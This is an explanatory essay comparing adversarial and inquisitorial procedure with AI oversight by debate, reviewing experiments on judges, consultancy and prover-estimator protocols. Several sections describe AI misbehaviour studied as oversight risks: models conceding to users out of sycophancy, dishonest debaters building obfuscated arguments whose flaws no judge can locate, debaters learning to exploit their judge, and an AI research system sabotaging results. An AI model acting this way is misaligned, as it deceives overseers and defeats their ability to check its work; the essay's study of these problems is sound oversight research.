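Suppose one document would settle a dispute in which each side is equally likely to be right. The plaintiff, whose office probably holds the document, has a 90 percent chance of finding it, and the defendant has a 10 percent chance. Each side shows the document only if it helps their case. If neither shows it, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the defendant, because a plaintiff who was right would probably have produced it. A judge who puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, and so rules for the defendant when neither side shows the document, will be right 95 percent of the time. A neutral investigator with a 50 percent chance of finding the document, the average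 of the two parties' chances, would be right only 75 percent of the time, because a failed search is not evidence for either side and the investigator would have to guess.

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* has a similar result in a more general model, where the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator's own investigation would be as informative, on average, as what the two parties know. In the simpler example, the adversarial procedure is better only if the parties are unequally informed. If each had a 50 percent chance of finding the document, silence would have a ratio of 1 and both procedures would be right 75 percent of the time.

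The judge therefore needs some idea of what evidence each side could have found. This is often easy to work out when a contract is missing, but very hard when a model has searched an unknown number of documents.

### Experts who drift towards their side

Rules of admissibility keep some evidence from a jury, usually because it is unreliable or because jurors would give it too much weight. In American federal courts, Rule 702 allows experts to testify if their specialized knowledge would help the court and they have applied suitable methods. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that the law generally presumes these experts are impartial.

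Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested that presumption in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts attended a two-day workshop, returned weeks later, met a real attorney and scored what they believed were files from a large review. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all of them received the same four files.

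Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution scores on a checklist for psychopathy averaged about three points higher in the three main cases. In nearly a third of all possible pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher.

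Not every expert showed the bias, but these were experienced professionals who had spent only a short time with a lawyer. In a real case, lawyers can also choose experts who already lean their way, which would widen the gap. Rule 702 does little about either problem, because experts on both sides can use the same accepted instrument and still disagree in a predictable direction. A judge who hears one expert from each side can correct for the bias by averaging their scores, if both are equally biased. If she hears only one expert, she has to guess how large the bias is.

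Who hires an expert can also affect which facts the expert emphasizes, without changing the conclusion. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. They told each participant that the defence, the accessory prosecution (which represents the victim in German courts) or the court had hired them. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the defence group emphasized evidence against the allegation more than the accessory prosecution group did.

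Half of the participants also had to compare the alternative explanations in a table, marking how well each piece of evidence fitted each one. This made no significant difference to either measure. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects, and few participants were certified specialists. The result is still a reason to doubt that filling in a table of both sides makes an arguer neutral.

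### Language models as judges

Suttle and Lillis tested how far advocates could sway language models if courts used the models to help decide cases. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so no answer was clearly right. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Then 20 versions of these and other models read the facts and one argument from each side and chose a winner, in about 24,000 trials.

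Each advocate model argued for both parties in every case, so knowing which model wrote an argument gave no information about who should win. If judges had ignored the quality of the advocacy, every advocate would have won half the time. The stronger advocate in a pair instead won 58 to 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won 63 to 91 percent of the time. For the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the range was 66 to 79 percent.

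A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model is a good judge. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, was the least affected by the quality of the advocates. But when the researchers presented the same two arguments in the opposite order, it changed its decision 58 percent of the time, about as often as if it had decided at random. After deciding a case without any arguments, it switched 82 percent of the time when it read a single argument for the other party. It apparently found both sides convincing and could not tell which was better.

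The large commercial models were much steadier, switching 7 to 19 percent of the time after reading one opposing argument. They seem to have resisted the stronger advocates partly because they had formed their own view of the case. Reversing the order of the arguments still changed 11 to 18 percent of their decisions. Some of that is randomness, since these models also contradicted themselves in 3 to 11 percent of trials when they heard no arguments. An overseer who uses a model as a judge can at least run each comparison in both orders and treat the result as inconclusive if the verdict changes.

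A stronger advocate may deserve to win more often if it finds a legal point the other missed. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, and those advocates beat the same model without the summary in all eight comparisons. Most of the differences were small, but they suggest legal content had some effect. Using more arguments helped with some judges and hurt with others, including Gemini 3 Pro.

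Human ratings are only a rough check on these results. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, barely more than chance. Both gave GPT-5.1 the highest overall rating. The model judges also favoured GPT-5.1, but they put GPT-4o last, which neither graduate did. Because the cases had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether the better advocates led the model judges to worse decisions.

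### Unequal advocates

A common objection to the adversarial system is that the side with the better lawyer wins. We can use the earlier toy model to gauge how serious this problem is. Suppose each side has an arguer, the side that is right gets a truth bonus of 1, and the judge finds for the better case. The results depend on the difference in skill between the two arguers.

| Difference in skill | Stronger advocate wins | Judge is right |
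|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 87% | 61% |
| 3 | 96% | 54% |

When the advocates' skills differ by 3, the verdict mostly reflects which side had the better advocate. But a judge who hears only one advocate, with a skill of 2, and doesn't adjust for that skill is right 57 percent of the time. Even an opponent with a skill of 0 would raise that to 61 percent, and an equally skilled opponent would raise it to 76 percent. Removing the opponent because the contest is unequal would therefore make her decisions worse.

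A judge who knows the size of the gap between the advocates can subtract it and be right 76 percent of the time in every row. Someone who sees only the verdict can also correct for the gap. With a gap of 2, a win for the stronger advocate has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in favour of that side, while a win for the weaker one has a ratio of about 14.

Unequal resources cause the same problem when advocates are equally skilled. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that uses the difference between each side's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who averages all the evidence, and finds that neither is always better. Suppose a court has ten measurements with random errors and takes the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. If the errors are evenly spread over a fixed range, the midpoint has less than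 half the variance of the average. If they follow a bell curve, it has almost twice the variance. In both cases, the two sides' exaggerations cancel on average, even if the jury knows nothing about strategy.

That stops being true if one side can afford a hundred measurements and the other only ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, the midpoint favours the richer side by about half a standard deviation on average. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that an adversarial criminal court can achieve a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that an inquisitorial one may be better overall. The state controls all spending on investigation in the inquisitorial system, while in the adversarial system spending depends mainly on each person's wealth.

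A user can match advocates more evenly than most courts do by having the same language model argue both sides with the same tools and word limit, unless the developer's policy favours one side. The user also needs to be able to tell which case is better, as GPT-5-nano's performance shows.

### Questioning a lone chatbot

When someone talks to a single chatbot, there is usually no opponent to present the facts the chatbot left out, and nobody makes it hand over the results of its searches. If it invents a source, it doesn't face prosecution, as a lying witness can. No judge removes inadmissible material before the user reads it.

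She can cross-examine the chatbot, but its answers may mislead her in the way Fluet and Lanzi describe. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving each model an argument against its original decision under two conditions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, was given only the facts and the opposing argument, its decision differed from the original 11 percent of the time. When it was also given its original decision, and the argument came as a user's reply, the figure was 55 percent. The argument was the same, so most of the extra changes probably came from a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1's decision differed more often in the first condition (17 percent) than in the second (11 percent).

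A chatbot's concession under questioning is therefore weak evidence that its first answer was wrong, at least for some models. The user can raise her objection in a new conversation that doesn't show the earlier answer or reveal which side she is on. She can also supply the missing re-examination by asking for the best reply to her objection before accepting the objection.

The burden of proof is easier to reproduce, because she can set it by herself. Before reading the chatbot's case, she can decide which belief she will keep if the case falls short and how strong the evidence must be to change it. If she waits until afterwards, the case may also persuade her to lower the standard.

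## What oversight by debate assumes

An overseer can give an AI system an opponent, which a lone chatbot lacks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed doing this during training. Two equally able systems answer the same question, usually in opposite ways, and take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than either system, decides which one made the most true and useful statements. Both systems learn from the resulting rewards, which are zero-sum.

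In this proposal, each system chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. The hope is that they will learn to give right answers because wrong ones lose. A trained system could then answer questions without a debate. In experiments, researchers usually assign the sides, so one system has to defend a wrong answer.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument, without comparing beaches or weather, until neither system can change the judge's mind. The complete case for an answer includes every possible point and reply and may be far too long to read, but a single line chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about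 the rest. In the same way, an amateur can learn from one game of Go which of two professionals is probably better, without understanding their moves.

### Tracing a false total to one entry

Suppose one system, the claimant, says that eight payments total $114, when the correct total is $104. The other system, the challenger, disputes this. The judge has time to add two numbers and look up one payment, but not to add up the whole list. In each round, the claimant must split the disputed total into two smaller totals that add up to it, and the challenger picks the one it considers false.

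| Claimant's figures | True figures | Challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Payments 1–8: $114 | $104 | The total |
| Payments 1–4: $54; payments 5–8: $60 | $54; $50 | Payments 5–8 |
| Payments 5–6: $23; payments 7–8: $37 | $23; $27 | Payments 7–8 |
| Payment 7: $21; payment 8: $16 | $21; $6 | Payment 8 |

The judge looks up payment 8, finds that it was $6, and rules against the claimant. The claimant could have put the extra $10 somewhere else or spread it over several payments, but two true halves can't add up to a false total, so the challenger could always have picked a false half. If the total had been right, the claimant could have given true figures throughout, and any payment the judge looked up would have matched.

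Longer lists need few extra rounds, since 1,024 payments take ten halvings and about a million take twenty. The judge still looks up only one payment. If she picked one of a million at random and it matched, she would learn almost nothing about the total. But a match at the end of a debate is strong evidence, provided the challenger could tell which half was false at every stage. Here it could do so by adding up the payments itself.

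Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may be true for some judges and questions and false for others. The assumption holds for the payments because a claimant who gives a false total has to defend it with more false figures, until one is simple enough to check.

The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and it identified 59.4 percent of digits correctly when the pixels were random. An honest and a dishonest debater then took turns choosing the pixels. Lying was harder when the dishonest debater had to commit to an answer. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time if its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4 percent if the opponent could win with any wrong digit.

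### What the theory proves

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems H can solve alone form the class P. If one system can show H a proposed solution, H can also handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find, as in sudoku.

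Suppose a second system can reply. The answer to a question q is then yes if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where 1 means that the judge accepts. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" and extends what the judge can decide. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

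The theorem shows that for any problem in PSPACE there is some polynomial-time judge for which perfect play leads to the right answer, but not that a particular person is such a judge. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. Debaters must also be unable to forge the facts they show the judge. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

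Under similar assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of cross-examination in which the claimant writes out every step of a calculation and the challenger points to one faulty step. If the calculation has s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits (yes-or-no values). For about a million steps that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and 3 give its two inputs and its output. The paper also proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge reads needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. These results don't count the work the challenger must do to find the faulty step.

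*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) addresses part of this problem with a version of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

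### Evenly matched debaters

If the claimant is much more capable than the challenger, it may be able to tell lies the challenger can't refute. Two copies of the same model would be equally capable, but they may still argue one side better than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when defending positions they already held. This favours the truth only if the model's belief is correct. Judges also favoured whichever debater spoke second, a bias overseers can avoid by having both debaters write at the same time.

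The challenger also needs to know what the claimant knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that a claimant shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from a similar system that can inspect its reasoning, but that this fails if the claimant is a stronger or very different model. The 2018 paper suggested giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal values a network computes as it produces a statement. That might reveal a deliberate lie to the other debater without making the lie easier to disprove to the judge.

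Similarity also has a disadvantage. If two copies of a model share a false belief, they will probably give the same wrong answer, and neither will challenge it.

### Parts that a judge can check

A conclusion drawn from several lines of evidence may be harder to split than a total, which is the sum of its parts. Suppose three studies support a drug but all analyse the same patients, so they should count as little more than one. A challenger who can dispute only one study has nothing to attack, because each study does support the drug. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments even without trying to sabotage anything. According to the paper's online summary, debate may not prevent this, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

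Chance causes a similar problem. If a claimant simulates a hundred coin tosses and reports a hundred heads, each toss is plausible on its own, so a judge who examines only one will find nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues recognized in 2018 that their halving method fails for simulations with random steps, because a dishonest claimant can choose the outcomes of those steps.

Debate also needs a judge whose errors are not systematic. If she answers a simple question correctly 80 percent of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of nine answers will be right 98 percent of the time. If she always gets the same fifth of questions wrong, asking again doesn't help, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards those questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also distinguishes noise, which enough sampling can remove, from errors that need separate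 treatment.

One commenter asked Irving about judges who always find positive-sounding claims more probable. Irving replied that such a bias could produce wrong answers even if the judges considered every branch of the argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that how far real judges fall short depends on who is judging.

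### Flaws that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a more basic problem from experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can find. The opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong.

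Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest claimant says that it has no factors, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and says that neither range contains one. An honest challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. It has to guess which range to dispute, and the claimant then divides that range in the same way. After ten divisions, the challenger has about a one in 1,024 chance of having reached the range that contains the smaller factor. The claimant therefore wins almost every time, using the same halving method that exposed the false total.

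Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, because they could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for every one they had been studying. To build one, a debater starts with the answer it must defend and picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if the answer is wrong. It argues that this claim implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. A debater can do this without knowing where the error is.

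The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since some honest arguments are long. Suppose the claimant gives a correct argument with a thousand steps, all of which are necessary. A dishonest challenger can say there must be a mistake somewhere but it doesn't know where. The judge then sees almost the same thing as when an honest challenger faces an obfuscated argument, because in both cases nearly every step she checks will be correct.

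Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments in which random checks would find any flaws. Such an argument must be short enough to search, or robust enough that many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to fail. They think many important decisions can't be justified this way. Experts' experience often justifies their being 90 percent sure of something even when they can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

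### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the challenger's job so that it no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The claimant, now called the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones.
2. The challenger, now called the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and how their truth is related.
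3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

The prover earns a reward only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose it gives ten supporting claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can conclude that one of the ten is false and assign each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and predicts that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator has correctly rejected the main conclusion without identifying the false claim.

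But an estimator could respond in the same way to an honest argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on a hundred steps, all true. The estimator treats one unknown step as false, so it gives each step a probability of 99 percent. It wrongly rejects the conclusion, but each probability is only one percentage point too low, so the prover has very little to gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable.

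An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two thirds of them were favourable. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4 percent chance of being overturned, however the errors are related. The argument with a hundred necessary steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1 percent chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

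The rewards also grow each round, so if the estimator lies at first, an honest prover can recover all its losses once the estimator, or finally the judge, gives the true answer. If the prover is dishonest, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the prover's expected gains low, even if the argument is unstable. In the proof, though, the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round, so the number of claims must stay small.

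The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but replied that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. An overseer could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was to do this without also rejecting honest arguments. In Barnes's view, the new protocol doesn't solve the original examples. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but leave open how often there is enough. Barnes also suggested that the honest debaters in the earlier experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

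### How many judgments a debate needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The claimant divides its claim into parts, and the challenger can either win the debate by showing that the argument is too fragile or choose one part at random to examine further. The argument's structure determines the probability of choosing each part, so the challenger doesn't need to know which parts are false.

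Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers correctly support it, and the claimant says that 66 do. If the claim is false, the claimant must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so a challenger that picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the claimant had said that only 50 papers supported it, a single error would overturn the majority, and a random pick might find that error only one time in fifty. In that case, the challenger can object that the argument is too fragile.

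Each paper may need its own debate. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, a false claim loses on average at least one in every 1,024 (4⁵) debates. An overseer would need about 3,100 debates, each ending in one human judgment, for a 95 percent chance of catching it. Checking everything at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each of five levels would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better than debate if it relies only on people's judgments and has no access to how they reach them.

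The judge who read 23 bits needed far less because her challenger could find the faulty step. When the challenger can't find it, the overseer has to compensate by repeating debates, and then even small random errors matter. If the judge gets 1 percent of final judgments wrong, a claimant that is always honest will lose 1 percent of debates, while a dishonest one may lose only about 1.1 percent. She would have to check each final question several times to tell the two claimants apart.

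In return, Li and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, which is that on each question the honest strategy is best for either debater whatever its opponent does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results against dishonest provers only on average, and the estimator may need a different strategy for each prover.

### Training and the safety case

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not find it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a system that starts lying again. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with an AI judge, concludes that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words per statement prevented this in its experiments, but may also stop a critic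 from explaining a subtle error.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. The systems learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or to say nothing informative. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn from this kind of training. Their evidence for this is limited because they used a very small model (about a billion parameters) that sometimes failed to output a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match the final judge's labels instead of using the rewards in the original protocol.

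Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a company would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, returns something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

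- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- A system that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
- The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim requires evidence that the system hasn't avoided high-reward strategies. If a challenger never tries a strong counterargument, training can't reinforce it, and the debaters may settle into bad play that looks stable. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get robust evidence of this. The second claim depends on good human judgments and on stability, and they leave the space for evidence of stability blank. They also warn that a claimant could use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last part would miss this.

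The argument depends on all four claims, so small doubts about each add up. Buhl and colleagues say nobody can yet turn their sketch into a strong argument for safety, and they suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour.

### What surviving a challenge is worth

A talk titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses the hope that people will fully understand why an answer is correct and won't have to defer much to the AI. The judge in the payments example doesn't reach that understanding. If payment 8 had matched, she would have accepted the total without knowing most of the other payments, because she trusted the challenger to lead her to any error.

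To estimate how much to trust a claim that survives debate, suppose that true claims survive 95 percent of the time, and so do false claims whose flaw the challenger can't find. Other false claims survive 10 percent of the time.

| False claims whose flaw the challenger can't find | False claims that survive | Likelihood ratio of surviving | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
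| 10% | 19% | 5.1 | 84% |
| 25% | 31% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 50% | 53% | 1.8 | 64% |
| All | 95% | 1 | 50% |

When a system is told to defend a claim, its bare assertion has a ratio of 1. Surviving a challenge raises the ratio well above 1 in the first row of the table but leaves it at 1 in the last. The overseer needs to know which row describes her situation, and training may shift it toward the last row, because debaters that learn to win may learn to make arguments with flaws that their opponents can't find.

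Rules that reject fragile arguments protect her from some of those flaws, but they make losing a debate less informative. Suppose the rules work perfectly, so that only 10 percent of false claims survive, but half of all true claims have no stable argument and always lose. Surviving a debate then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. A claim that had a 50 percent chance of being true before the debate would still have a 37 percent chance after losing, compared with 5 percent if every true claim had a stable argument.

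## How well people and models judge AI debates

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers and count how often the judge picks the right side. A judge who is right 80 percent of the time after a debate may have been right just as often before it, so the count means little without that comparison.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with having the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same kind of situation as a consultancy judge, although an ordinary model chooses its own answer.

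That difference can make debate look better than it is. If a consultant chooses which answer to defend and chooses correctly 80 percent of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 80 percent of the time. If a coin toss decides which answer it defends, the same judge will be right only half the time, and debate will easily beat consultancy.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring how much a method favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge, which is closer to what matters in training.

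### Questions about a text the judge can't see

The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with longer debates between people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, but the judge hadn't. In each turn they could write up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

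Judges started with almost no idea of the answer. They were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after a consultancy. If a judge is equally accurate whichever answer is true, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 5.3 after a debate and 2.8 after a consultancy. Debates were shorter, and judges saw only 3.5 percent of the story on average.

Human consultants who defended a wrong answer convinced the judge 40 percent of the time. If half of the consultants defended the right answer, the overall accuracy implies that judges accepted right answers about 88 percent of the time. A convinced judge was then evidence for the consultant's answer with a likelihood ratio of only 2.2, while an unconvinced judge was evidence against it with a ratio of 5. The earlier toy model predicts this pattern for a skilled arguer.

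GPT-4, the model Michael and colleagues tested, was much worse at lying. Judges accepted its answer 74 percent of the time when it was right and 13 percent when it was wrong, so they were 5.7 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. It also debated poorly, rarely engaging with its opponent's points and quoting less than half as much as people did. With GPT-4 arguing, judges were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent after a consultancy, not a significant difference.

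Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should work better as arguers become more skilled, while consultancy should work worse. The judges' mistakes support this. In 52 percent of the consultancies they misjudged, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant could presumably hide it even better. In 46 percent of the debates they misjudged, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. A more skilled debater might have found it, though the dishonest debater would also have been more skilled.

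Other mistakes were the judge's fault. In a quarter of the debates judged wrongly, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95 percent sure after a debate, they were right 88 percent of the time, so their ratio of right to wrong verdicts was about 7, when their confidence implied at least 19.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and again hid the text from the judge. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, against a baseline of 60 percent. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

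Kenton and colleagues then included tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate still tended to beat consultancy on these tasks, but by less, and it wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier gain had probably come from the quotations, which a judge can use without deciding whom to trust. When the judge can already see the whole problem, the debaters can offer only reasoning, which she has to be able to check.

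### People who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of competing statements about ten technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. The five human experiments had 507 participants, but the main results come from 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant.

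Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent, while accuracy fell from 51.3 percent to 48.8 percent after consultancy. The difference is clearer in the number of people who changed their answers.

| Method | Began wrong and switched | Began right and switched | Likelihood ratio of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 3.3 |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 0.9 |

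People who changed their minds after a debate had learned something, unlike those who did so after a consultancy. But consultancy raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

The groups were small and started at different levels, so the 9-point gap between their final accuracies could easily be due to chance. The debate group began below 50 percent, so guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy. But people changed right answers only about a third as often as wrong ones, and guessing would have changed both equally often.

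Even after a debate, one judge's verdict is weak evidence. If she is right 57.6 percent of the time whichever of the two statements is true, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.576 / 0.424, or about 1.4. That would raise an overseer's probability that the statement she chose is true from 50 percent to 58 percent. With only 92 judges, sampling error alone gives the ratio a range of about 0.9 to 2.1.

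The experiment can't test that symmetry assumption. In all ten topics, the true side held that the technology exists or that scientists are making progress on it, and the false side denied this. If debate only made people more willing to believe in impressive technology, it would have raised scores here but lowered them on questions where the sceptics were right.

How much a verdict should count also depends on what the judge believed beforehand. Among people who began with the right general view of a technology, accuracy rose from 62 percent to 70 percent. Those who began with the wrong view improved more, from 20 percent to 44 percent, but were still slightly less accurate than random guessing. An overseer who doesn't know which view is right can't tell which group a judge belongs to.

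The overseer can ask how confident the judge is. Carro and colleagues pooled all the judges who had read a debate on the question they answered, including those who later discussed it with others, and 61 percent were right. Among the 28 percent who were at least 85 percent confident, 75 percent were right, a ratio of about 3 right verdicts to 1 wrong. The overseer could act on the confident verdicts and look for other evidence on the rest.

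According to Carro and colleagues, a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues also recruited people with opposing prior beliefs. Its judges, some of them sceptical of mainstream science, assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate beat consultancy there too, but people gained less from it than in the later study, perhaps because they were more often right to begin with. People also tend to hold firmer opinions about these subjects than about black-hole photographs.

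### Adding more judges

An overseer could also consult several people. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three, so that all the members of a group had read the same debate. The majority was right in 62.5 percent of groups. Giving more weight to confident votes raised that to 65.3 percent, compared with 45.8 percent before the debates. A weighted vote therefore has a ratio of about 1.9, under the same symmetry assumption.

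This is roughly what one would expect from independent judges. If three people are each right 57.6 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority will be right about 61 percent of the time. A majority of 101 such judges would be right about 94 percent of the time, but only if their mistakes were still unrelated.

Discussing the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading it didn't make people more accurate, as 63 percent were right before the discussion and 62 percent after it. Collecting people's votes separately would be simpler and, on this evidence, at least as accurate.

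### When models are the judges

Language models are much cheaper judges than people, and a company that used debate in training would need a very large number of verdicts. Carro and colleagues also had several models judge the debates. The table shows how often each model was right when the researchers had not told it what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Likelihood ratio of the final verdict |
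|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 3.8 |
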